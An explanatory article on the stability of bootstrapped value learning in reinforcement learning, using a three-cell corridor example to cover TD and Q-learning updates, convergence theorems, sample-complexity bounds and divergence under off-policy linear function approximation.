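# Stability of bootstrapped value learning: what a convergence guarantee tells us about a reinforcement learner's behaviour

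## What is a bootstrapped value estimate, and what does it mean for it to converge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward for a good decision often arrives late. A chess move, for example, may decide a game that ends forty moves later. Many agents therefore learn a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from each situation. To learn it quickly, they use bootstrapping, which means correcting the estimate for one situation using the current estimate for the next, rather than waiting for all of the reward to arrive.

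Sutton's 1988 paper, which treated bootstrapping methods in general, traced them to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The program compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to modify the earlier evaluation. When an agent learns from its own estimates in this way, the estimates might never settle, or might settle on the wrong values. Mathematicians have proved that they do settle under idealised conditions. It is harder to determine how much we can infer from such a proof about what the agent will then do, and this requires exact definitions.

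### A corridor with three cells

Suppose a small robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right. Moving right from cell 3 takes it to a charging dock and earns a reward of 1. Moving left from cell 1 takes it down a staircase and earns nothing. Either move ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a grid of the same shape.

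The corridor is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always move right".

The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

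G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A constant reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, which roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. In the corridor, only cell 3 has any value when γ = 0, while at γ = 1 moving left from cell 2 is worth as much as moving right, because the robot can always turn round later.

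The value function v(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. For "always move right" and γ = 0.9, the true values are v(3) = 1, v(2) = 0.9 and v(1) = 0.81. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

### Three update rules

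The robot does not know v, so it keeps an estimate V(s) for each cell and adjusts it after experience. The simplest rule waits until the episode is over, looks at the return G that actually followed the visit to s, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

Monte Carlo: V(s) ← V(s) + α · (G − V(s))

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Temporal-difference learning, in its basic form TD(0), waits only one step. It uses the reward r and the next state s′:

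TD(0): V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, and r + γV(s′) is the bootstrapped target. Sutton and Barto explain in *Temporal-Difference Learning* that this target is an estimate both because it rests on a single sample of what might happen next and because it uses V(s′) in place of the unknown true value. A Monte Carlo target is an estimate only for the first reason. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also describes temporal-difference learning as sampling combined with bootstrapping, and notes the practical advantage that the agent can compute the target at every step without a complete episode.

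Sutton and Barto's example of a drive home compares the Monte Carlo and TD(0) updates. The reward is minutes elapsed, and γ = 1. On leaving the highway, a driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. That stretch takes 10 minutes, and the driver then correctly expects 3 more, so the drive from the highway exit takes 23 minutes. The Monte Carlo error at the exit is 23 − 15 = 8, and with α = ½ the estimate rises by 4, but only once the driver is home. The TD error at the exit is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, so TD(0) raises the estimate by 2.5 as soon as the driver meets the truck. The remaining TD errors are 3 and 0, so the TD errors sum to 8, the same as the Monte Carlo error. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error at a state always equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onward.

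To choose actions as well as predict, an agent can keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The best-known rule is Q-learning:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target is therefore computed as if the agent will act greedily from s′ onwards, whatever it actually does.

### How a target carries information and error backwards

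With α = 1, each update replaces the old estimate with its target, so the arithmetic is easy to do by hand. The robot starts each episode in cell 1 and moves right three times, updating each cell's estimate as it leaves that cell. The table shows the TD(0) estimates from two starting points, one with every estimate at zero and one with a badly wrong estimate of 5 for cell 3. Each triple lists V(1), V(2), V(3).

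| | Start from zero | Start with an error in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5 |
| After episode 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 4.5, 1 |
| After episode 2 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 4.05, 0.9, 1 |
| After episode 3 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

In the left-hand column, the effect of the reward moves back one cell per episode. Episode 1 changes only the value of cell 3, because the targets for the other two cells are still zero. In episode 2 the target for cell 2 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in episode 3 the target for cell 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Murphy works through Q-learning on the same corridor with a robot that sometimes wanders back and forth, and the values of moving right appear in the same order, first 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Monte Carlo would have got all three values right after one episode, so bootstrapping is the slower method in a corridor without randomness.

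The right-hand column shows the error moving back through the cells in the same way. Cell 3's estimate starts 4 too high. One episode later cell 2's is 3.6 too high, and after another cell 1's is 3.24 too high, so the error is multiplied by γ with each step back. It eventually disappears because the update at cell 3 uses a real reward and no estimate.

Now suppose someone lifts the robot out of the corridor whenever it reaches cell 3. The data then never include the step to the dock, so nothing corrects V(3). The estimates settle at 4.05, 4.5 and 5, which are all wrong even though every TD error in the data is zero.

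### What bootstrapping buys

Bootstrapping is useful because returns are noisy. Suppose the dock now works only some of the time, and the robot has recorded ten episodes. Nine began in cell 3, and seven of these earned the reward. The tenth began in cell 2, passed through cell 3 and earned nothing. Monte Carlo gives cell 2 the value 0, since the only return observed from there was 0. TD(0), run over the same ten episodes until its estimates settle, calculates cell 2's value from cell 3's. Seven of the ten visits to cell 3 earned the reward, so cell 3 has the value 0.7 and cell 2 has the value 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the corridor really is Markov, the TD(0) estimate for cell 2 is much better, because it uses all ten episodes where Monte Carlo uses one. This advantage disappears if the dock's chance of working depends on whether the robot came from cell 2.

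A bootstrapped estimate is biased but often has lower variance than a Monte Carlo estimate, a tradeoff described in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023), Cheikhi and Russo proved that, for a finite set of states, the mean squared error of the TD value estimate is never larger than that of the Monte Carlo estimate as the number of episodes grows. TD can be far more precise when estimating the difference in value between two states. TD(λ) provides a range of methods between the two by averaging over targets that look different numbers of steps ahead, with λ = 0 giving TD(0) and λ = 1 giving Monte Carlo.

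In a recent example from robot learning, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained a model to estimate, at each moment of a robot's attempt at a task, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The ideal bootstrapped target and the Monte Carlo target have the same expected value in this setting, but the bootstrapped version scored substantially higher on temporal consistency. Temporal consistency doesn't quite measure accuracy, since estimates can change smoothly over time and still be wrong.

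Bootstrapping also has a drawback when states share parameters. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) describes "leakage", in which a poor fit at one state adds error to the estimates of other states whose targets depend on it. Monte Carlo targets contain no estimates, so they pass on much less of this error.

### The Bellman equation

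The true value function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

E is the average over the actions the policy may take and the rewards and next states that may follow. In the original corridor, with the reliable dock and the policy "always move right", the equations are v(3) = 1, v(2) = 0.9v(3) and v(1) = 0.9v(2). The TD(0) target is one sample of the right-hand side, with the estimate V in place of v.

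When the equation covers every state and γ is below 1, the true value function is its only solution. Suppose there were two solutions, and look at the state where they differ most, by an amount D. The rewards cancel, so the gap at that state equals γ times an average of the gaps at the next states. None of those exceeds D. Hence D is at most γD, which is possible only if D is zero. (The convergence theorems for tables of values build on the same shrinkage.)

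The argument fails if a state is left out. Without the equation for cell 3, the values 0.81c, 0.9c and c are a solution for any number c. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proved more generally that if the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy would reach from the states they do contain, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the equation exactly on the data. The paper distinguishes the value error, which is the difference between an estimate and the true value, from the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the estimate is put in. The Bellman error is the average TD error, up to sign. An agent can measure TD errors from its data, but it can seldom measure the value error, because it does not know the true values.

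Q-learning is designed to solve a different equation, in which the agent acts as well as possible from the next state onwards: q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)]. Its solution gives the value of each action under the best policy, and the greedy policy for that solution is optimal.

### Whose data, and what kind of function

Learning is on-policy when the agent estimates the value of the same policy that generates the data, and off-policy when the two policies differ. Using TD(0) to evaluate "always move right" is on-policy if the robot always moves right. Q-learning is off-policy, since it estimates the values of the best policy while the robot may be exploring at random. Off-policy learning is more flexible about data. Murphy notes that Q-learning can use transitions from older versions of the policy or from another system's logs. But the choice of data also determines the sampling distribution,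 which is how often each state and action appears in the updates, and the coverage, which is how well the data include what the evaluated policy would reach. Coverage is poor, for example, when someone always lifts the robot out at cell 3.

So far each cell has had its own entry in a table. Real tasks have far too many states for that, so agents use function approximation, which computes values from a formula with fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. A linear function computes V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + w_d x_d(s), where the x's are fixed numerical features of the state and the w's are the parameters. A neural network also learns the features themselves. In both cases the TD(0) rule changes each parameter in proportion to the TD error and to that parameter's effect on V(s).

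A linear function with a single parameter, V(s) = w × (cell number), cannot produce 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for any choice of w, so some error is certain. Starting from w = 0 with α = 0.1, one visit to the dock from cell 3 raises w to 0.3 and changes all three estimates at once, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Any update that raises the estimate for cell 2 also raises the estimate for cell 3, and with it the target for cell 2. Under some sampling distributions, this feedback makes the parameters grow without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the assumption that convergence for tables carries over to neural networks among the field's common pitfalls.

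### Four claims about a learner

"The value estimates are stable" can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings. Vₖ denotes the estimates after k updates.

Claim 1, bounded: there is some number that no estimate Vₖ(s) ever exceeds in size.

Claim 2 is that the estimates converge, meaning that each Vₖ(s) approaches a single limit as k grows. When the data are random, the theorems usually establish this with probability 1. The natural candidate for the limit is a fixed point, a setting of the parameters at which the expected update is zero.

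Claim 3 is that the estimates are accurate, meaning close to the true values v(s), either in every state or on average under a stated distribution of states.

Claim 4, good decisions: the greedy policy for the estimates earns close to the highest return that any policy could earn.

No claim in this list implies the next.

- Bounded estimates need not converge, because with a constant step size and a dock that works only some of the time, they go on shifting after each success or failure and never leave the range from 0 to 1.
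- Convergent estimates need not be accurate, because the robot that never reaches the dock settles at 4.05, 4.5 and 5.
- Accurate estimates need not produce good decisions, because in cell 2 of the original corridor, where moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.73, errors of less than 0.1 can put left first and send the robot back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever, earning nothing.

A good policy also does not require accurate value estimates. For example, adding 100 to the estimated value of every action in every state leaves the greedy policy unchanged.

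## What do the theorems for tables of values prove, and how long does convergence take?

The most complete convergence theorems are for learners that keep a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. Watkins outlined a proof for Q-learning in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) presented it in detail. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) then used stochastic approximation to prove convergence under more general conditions. Stochastic approximation is the theory of solving an equation when every evaluation of it is noisy.

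### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem for Q-learning has five conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- The agent updates every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.

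If all five conditions hold, then with probability 1 every entry Q(s, a) converges to q(s, a), the value of that action under the best policy.

Two of the conditions can be relaxed somewhat. Tsitsiklis noted that the 1992 proof relied on bounded rewards, and that it also covered γ = 1 for tasks in which every policy eventually ends the episode. The usual example of suitable step sizes is αₙ = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the squares add up to about 1.64.

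With a table, the estimates stay bounded and converge to the true values, so the greedy policy becomes optimal after some finite time. In the corridor with the reliable dock and γ = 0.9, the smallest gap between the values of two actions is 0.17, in cell 2. Once every entry is within 0.085 of its true value, half that gap, the greedy policy is optimal and stays optimal. This holds even if the robot moves at random the whole time, provided that it keeps trying every action in every cell.

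### The proof in outline

Suppose the agent knew all the probabilities. It could then replace each entry with the exact average of its target, E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)], an operation called the Bellman operator. Let D be the largest error in the table. If every number in a list changes by at most D, the largest number also changes by at most D, so the agent's estimate of the best value available in s′ is wrong by at most D. As in the argument that the Bellman equation has only one solution, averaging doesn't increase this bound and discounting multiplies it by γ. One sweep through the table therefore cuts the largest error to at most γD, and k sweeps cut it to at most γᵏD. With γ = 0.99, 69 sweeps are enough to halve it.

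A real agent sees only one sampled target at a time, which is the exact average plus noise. Small steps average the noise away if they meet two conditions. The first is that the step sizes have an infinite sum, which lets the starting error disappear. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on towards a fixed target, the sum is finite and half of the starting error remains forever. The second is that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. Each update adds noise with a variance proportional to α², so the total variance of the noise still to come then shrinks towards zero.

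The targets also move, because they contain estimates, so the proof has to combine the two arguments. It begins with a bound. If no reward is larger than R in size and every entry starts within R/(1−γ) of zero, no target can exceed R + γR/(1−γ), which is R/(1−γ) again. The entries therefore never leave that range. (With linear function approximation this argument fails, and boundedness needs a separate proof.)

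Suppose that from some moment on no error exceeds D. Then every target is, on average, within γD of the true value. The agent keeps updating every entry and the noise averages out, so each entry's error eventually stays below, say, the midpoint of γD and D. Once this holds for every entry, the same argument applies with the midpoint in place of D. The bound shrinks by the same factor in every round, so the errors go to zero. Each round takes a finite time, but the argument gives no upper limit on that time.

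### What a machine-checked proof adds

Zhang (2025) wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* also covers TD learning with linear functions. The Q-learning proof replaces the successive rounds with a single smooth measure of the whole table's error and shows that this measure shrinks on average.

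The formal theorem is narrower than the one above. The agent must follow one fixed policy. Under that policy, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the possible numbers of steps between visits to a pair must not all be multiples of some number greater than 1. The step size at time t must be 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 is an artifact of the proof. For samples that are independent rather than taken from one continuous run, Zhang formalised the theorem for any step sizes that meet the two sum conditions.

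The early proofs let the step size for an entry depend on how often the agent had visited that entry, but practitioners rarely keep such counts. In the formal version, Zhang's step sizes depend only on the overall time t, which is closer to practice. This makes the proof harder, because Zhang must show that the step sizes applied to each entry still have an infinite sum.

A machine check makes a hidden mistake in the proof far less likely. This is valuable because published work in the field has contained serious errors. Zhang lists a peer-reviewed paper from 2012 with a major result that was entirely wrong, and a well-known textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Mathematicians also skip steps that look obvious. One formula for an average over future states, which a mathematician would write down without comment, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, roughly a tenth of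 the project.

The check confirms only that the conclusion follows from the conditions. Someone still has to establish that a particular robot's task meets those conditions and that its software performs the update correctly. Zhang did not formalise a rate of convergence or the common case in which the agent changes its behaviour as its estimates change.

### A limit without a deadline

Convergence means that for any error greater than zero, there is some number of updates after which the estimates stay within that error of their limit. That number can be arbitrarily large, so a proof of convergence doesn't bound the error after a given amount of training. A finite record of training can't establish convergence by itself either, because two learners could have identical estimates for their first trillion updates and still approach different limits.

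A very small example makes the point. Take one state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 0. Its true value is 0. Let the first estimate be 1, the discount factor 0.99 and the step size at update n equal to 1/n. The update is then

V ← V + (1/n) · (0 + 0.99V − V) = (1 − 0.01/n) · V

After n updates the estimate is the product of the factors (1 − 0.01/1), (1 − 0.01/2) and so on up to (1 − 0.01/n), which is roughly n^(−0.01). It is 0.93 after a thousand updates, 0.87 after a million and 0.81 after a billion. Halving the original error takes about 10³⁰ updates. A computer making a billion updates a second would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe to do that many.

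Every condition of the theorem holds here, and there is no noise. The problem is the step size of 1/n, which makes the estimate a plain average of all past targets. Bootstrapped targets improve as learning goes on, but a plain average gives the oldest and worst of them the same weight as the newest. Equal weights would be ideal if the targets were noisy measurements of one fixed number.

This learner would also appear to have finished learning. After a million updates, the next one changes the estimate by less than 0.00000001, and the TD error is about 0.009. But the value error is still 0.87, about a hundred times larger than the TD error.

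Other step sizes give very different results on the same problem:

| Step size at update n | Updates needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 |
| 1/(1 + 0.01n) | 100 |
| 0.1 | 693 |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 700,000 |
| 1/n | about 10³⁰ |

Three of these schedules, 1/(1 + 0.01n), 1/n^0.8 and 1/n, satisfy the theorem's conditions on step sizes. The theorem therefore gives the same guarantee for a schedule that needs 100 updates as for one that needs 10³⁰. The constant step sizes do well here only because the example has no noise.

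### How many updates are enough

*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that the small example reflects a general pattern. It proves that with step sizes of 1/n^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the time Q-learning needs to converge grows polynomially in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). With step sizes of 1/n, the paper's bound grows exponentially in the horizon, and it gives a simple example in which the convergence time does grow exponentially. The exponential bound contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), which for γ = 0.99 is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

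Later work kept the polynomial growth and looked for the right exponent. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled it for an agent with a simulator that supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is to bring every entry of the table within ε of its true value with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices is

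(number of states × number of actions) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

The best earlier bounds had a fifth power of 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues constructed a task with only four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs at least about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds. This lower bound holds for every constant step size and every schedule of the form 1/(1 + c(1−γ)n), so no choice within those families can reduce the fourth power.

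With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and the formula gives around 100 million samples for each state-action pair to get every estimate within 1 of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because of the exponent, lengthening the effective horizon from ten steps to a hundred multiplies the requirement by 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and many tasks are much easier, but the theorem alone gives no grounds for assuming that a particular task is one of them.

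The number of samples TD learning needs to evaluate a fixed policy grows with the third power of the effective horizon, and no method can improve on that in the worst case. The third power is also the best possible for finding the optimal action values. Methods that first estimate the environment's probabilities and then solve the Bellman equation achieve it, and so do versions of Q-learning with extra noise reduction. Plain Q-learning needs more samples by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which Li and colleagues traced to the maximum in its target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and noise independently makes each estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 rather than 0. Bootstrapping then carries this overestimate back to earlier states.

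When the data come from an agent's own behaviour, rather than a simulator that samples every state-action pair equally, the rarest pair can delay convergence of the whole table. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, give a bound on Q-learning's convergence time that grows with the cube of 1/p, where p is the share of the data that the rarest pair makes up. Their method applies to many algorithms and they do not present the bound as tight, so the actual time may be shorter, but it can still be enormous. In a longer corridor with a staircase beside every cell, where any move to the left ends the episode, a robot that starts in cell 1 and moves at random reaches cell 31 about once in a billion episodes. The robot would visit that cell infinitely often in an infinite run, as the theorem requires, but would probably never reach it in a real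 run.

Chen and Maguluri also explain why the schedules in the table above differ so much. With step sizes of the form a/(n + h), the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n if a is above a threshold that depends on the problem. If a is below the threshold, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The schedule 1/n has a = 1, whereas 1/(1 + 0.01n) equals 100/(n + 100) and so has a = 100. Steps of a/(n + h)^z, with z between 0 and 1, reduce the error more slowly than a well-chosen a/(n + h), but their rate does not depend on choosing a correctly, so an engineer who doesn't know the threshold may reasonably prefer them.

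The most recent overview is *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues. They argue that the early theorems offer limited guidance on how much data an agent needs, because the theorems hold the size of the problem fixed while the number of samples goes to infinity. Sharp answers now exist for several kinds of table-based problem. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether methods that never build a model of the environment can match the best possible data efficiency in every regime while keeping their memory advantage.

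### What the conditions exclude

Real tasks often break the theorem's conditions, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

**Hidden state.** The Markov condition fails when the agent cannot see everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor reports only "end cell" or "middle cell", so that cells 1 and 3 look the same. Both moves from the middle then lead to the same reading, so the table gives them equal value, although moving right is better. The estimates can still converge. If the robot starts each episode in cell 1 and moves at random, its estimate for moving right from an "end cell" settles at 0.64. If it starts in cell 3, the same estimate settles at 0.94. The true values of that move are 0.81 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 3. Convergence therefore does not rule out hidden state. A test for it is discussed later, with the other measurements.

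**A changing environment.** The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, but they change when equipment wears out, customers develop new habits or other agents are learning at the same time. The shrinking steps that guarantee convergence when the probabilities are fixed make the agent slow to adjust when they change. Suppose the dock works for the robot's first 1,000 visits and then breaks for good. With a step size of 1/n, the estimate for moving right from cell 3 is still 0.5 after another 1,000 visits, and takes 9,000 visits after the breakdown to fall to 0.1. With a constant step size of 0.1, it falls below 0.1 in 22 visits.

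**Constant step sizes.** This is one reason many practitioners use constant step sizes, even though their squares have an infinite sum and the theorem no longer applies. Chen and Maguluri prove a weaker result for this case. If the constant step size is small enough, the effect of the starting estimates shrinks geometrically, but the bound on the mean squared error still includes a term proportional to the step size. If the dock works 70% of the time, the estimate for moving right from cell 3 ends up fluctuating around 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for a step size of 0.1 and about 0.03 for a step size of 0.01. That is good enough for many purposes, but the result only guarantees that the estimates stay near the right values. The engineer has to decide whether they are close enough to separate the best action from the second best.

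**Exploration that stops.** An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never find out that it is wrong. Suppose there is a reward of 0.1 at the bottom of the corridor's staircase, and the robot starts in cell 1 with every estimate at zero. If it goes left first, its estimate for left becomes positive while the one for right stays at zero. A greedy robot then goes left forever and earns 0.1 each time, even though moving right is worth 0.81. Its estimates still converge, and the one for left is correct.

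The usual remedy is to take occasional random actions. This satisfies the theorem if it continues for ever, but the robot then behaves differently from the greedy policy whose values it is learning. Suppose one route to the dock takes five steps along the edge of a staircase, and another takes nine steps well away from it. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.96 to a robot that never slips, and the long one 0.92. If exploration sends the robot over the edge on 5% of its steps there, the short route is worth only about 0.74, while the long one is still worth over 0.9. Q-learning converges to the values for the robot that never slips, so it ranks the short route higher.

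On-policy methods instead learn the value of what the agent actually does, including its exploration. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that several such methods converge, both when exploration fades and when it continues. They too gave a small example in which the best action depends on whether the agent will keep exploring. Anyone who cites a convergence theorem for an exploring agent therefore needs to check which policy's values the estimates converge to.

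Some tables are too large to fill in. A robot arm with ten joints and a hundred positions for each has 10²⁰ states, and visiting each of them once would take more than 3,000 years at a billion updates a second. Such an agent has to use function approximation, and the proof then no longer holds. The proof assumes that updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, so an entry that has come within the smaller bound stays there while the agent works on the rest. This assumption fails when states share parameters.

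## How does the choice of training states decide whether learning is stable?

When states share parameters, updating one state's value can also change the target of that update. This feedback either dies out or builds up, depending on how often the agent updates each state. The effect is easiest to see when the agent only predicts the returns of one fixed policy, using a linear function of the features.

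### The average update

With linear function approximation, TD(0) changes the parameters as follows:

w ← w + α · (r + γx(s′)ᵀw − x(s)ᵀw) · x(s)

Here w is the list of parameters, x(s) is the list of features of state s, and x(s)ᵀw is the estimate V(s). Each term in the change is either independent of w or proportional to it. The average change over the training data therefore has the form α(b − Aw), where b is the average of r · x(s) and

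A = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ

- Φ is a table with one row of features per state, so Φw lists all the estimates. Φᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
- D has the sampling distribution on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its entry d(s) is the share of updates that the agent makes at state s.
- P holds the transition probabilities of the policy under evaluation, and I is the identity matrix.

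The rewards appear only in b. The average update is zero at the solution of Aw = b, so this fixed point depends on both A and b. Whether the parameters approach it depends on A alone, because if w differs from the fixed point by e, one average update turns the difference into (I − αA)e.

With a single parameter, A is a number. The difference shrinks for a small enough α if A is positive, and grows for every α if A is negative. With several parameters, the eigenvalues of A must have positive real parts for the difference to shrink. In *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) call an algorithm stable when its average update converges to one fixed point from any start. They treat stability as a prerequisite for the convergence of the real, noisy algorithm, not a proof of it.

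The eigenvalue condition holds if A is positive definite, which is often easier to show. Positive definite means that yᵀAy is above zero for every nonzero list of numbers y.

### Why on-policy sampling works

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 when the agent samples states as often as the evaluated policy visits them in the long run. The central step is to show that A is positive definite. Take any nonzero y and let v = Φy, so that v(s) is a number for each state. Multiplying out the formula for A gives

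yᵀAy = E[v(s)²] − γE[v(s)v(s′)]

where s follows the sampling distribution and s′ is the state one step later under the policy. The product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. Hence

yᵀAy ≥ (1 − γ/2) · E[v(s)²] − (γ/2) · E[v(s′)²]

If s follows the policy's long-run distribution, so does s′, because one more step leaves that distribution unchanged. The two averages are then equal, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)E[v(s)²], which is positive. Informally, an on-policy agent cannot keep using a state's value in its targets without also updating that value.

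The proof assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others. If some features are redundant, the parameters may settle on any of several settings that give the same estimates. The theorem also covers TD(λ) with a constant λ. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) gives a counterexample in which λ varies from state to state and A is not positive definite, even with on-policy data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimates converge to the true values, since a linear function may be unable to represent them.

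### Two states and one parameter

A two-state chain shows what happens under other sampling distributions. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0 and γ is 0.99. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight w the estimated values are w and 2w. The true values are given by w = 0. Sutton and colleagues credit this kind of example to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

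At state 1 the TD error is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w, and the feature is 1, so the update adds 0.98αw to w. The update tries to bring the estimate for state 1 closer to its target, but it raises the target by almost twice as much. At state 2 the TD error is 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.02w, and the feature is 2, so the update subtracts 0.04αw. If a share d of the updates takes place at state 1, then

A = −0.98d + 0.04(1 − d) = 0.04 − 1.02d

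This is zero at d = 0.04/1.02, or about 3.9%. It takes 24.5 updates at state 2 to undo one update at state 1. The table shows the effect of repeated average updates with α = 0.1.

| Share of updates at state 1 | A | Effect on w |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.040 | halves in 173 updates |
| 1% | 0.030 | halves in 232 updates |
| 3% | 0.009 | halves in 737 updates |
| 5% | −0.011 | doubles in 630 updates |
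| 10% | −0.062 | doubles in 112 updates |
| 50% | −0.470 | doubles in 15 updates |

If the agent alternates between the two states and starts from w = 1, w is about 7,700 after 200 updates, and the estimate for state 2 is over 15,000. A smaller step size only delays this growth.

An agent that follows the chain leaves state 1 after one step and never returns, so d falls towards zero and learning is stable. But learning can diverge even on data from the right policy if someone changes how often each state is updated. Suppose an engineer cuts off each run after 25 updates and restarts in state 1. With a small step size, the one update at state 1 adds 0.98αw to w and the 24 updates at state 2 together subtract about 0.96αw, so w grows without limit. If each run lasts 26 updates, w shrinks to zero.

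The threshold also depends on the discount factor. It is 33% for γ = 0.9 and 0.4% for γ = 0.999. For γ below 0.5, learning on this chain is stable under every sampling distribution. The correction at state 2 is proportional to 1 − γ, so it weakens as the effective horizon grows.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995. The standard version has seven states and eight parameters, one for each state and one that all seven share. The value estimate for each of the first six states is twice its own parameter plus the shared one. The estimate for the seventh state is its own parameter plus twice the shared one. All rewards are zero. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, but the agent visits all seven equally often.

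Suppose every upper state has the same positive TD error g, and the agent updates each of them once with a small step size α. Each upper state's own parameter rises by 2αg, which adds 4αg to its estimate. The shared parameter rises by αg with each of the six updates, which adds another 6αg, so each upper estimate rises by 10αg in total. The shared parameter counts double in the seventh state, so the estimate there rises by 12αg, and with γ = 0.99 the target for the upper states rises by about 11.9αg. The target rises more than the upper estimates do, so the updates increase the TD error they were meant to reduce. The seventh state's own update counteracts this increase, but is too weak to stop it.

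Baird's features can represent the true values with every parameter set to zero, so the divergence does not come from a function that is too simple for the task. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) describes the features as designed to cause instability, and reports that every method except gradient TD and residual gradient methods diverges on the canonical version.

These failures arise when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are used together, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three makes learning stable in the two-state chain.

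- With a separate parameter for each state, the estimate for state 2 shrinks by itself and the estimate for state 1 follows it to zero, at any mix of the two states.
- With Monte Carlo targets, which are always 0 here, every update moves w towards 0.
- With on-policy sampling, almost all updates take place at state 2.

The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. At d = 3%, all three ingredients are present and learning still converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Baird's example involves no deep network, although deep Q-learning combines all three ingredients and relies on other techniques to keep learning stable in practice.

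### How far from on-policy is too far?

The inequality in the on-policy proof also gives a test for other sampling distributions. For each state, compare two shares: how often the agent updates it, and how often the evaluated policy would arrive in it one step after a sampled state. Let h be the largest ratio of arrivals to updates. Then E[v(s′)²] is at most h times E[v(s)²], and A is positive definite whenever

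γ < 2/(1 + h)

When training is on-policy, h is 1 and the condition holds for every γ below 1. For γ = 0.99, h must be below about 1.02, so no state can be more than about 2% more common among the arrivals than among the updates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the two-state chain, it guarantees stability only up to d = 2.0%, which is about half the true threshold.

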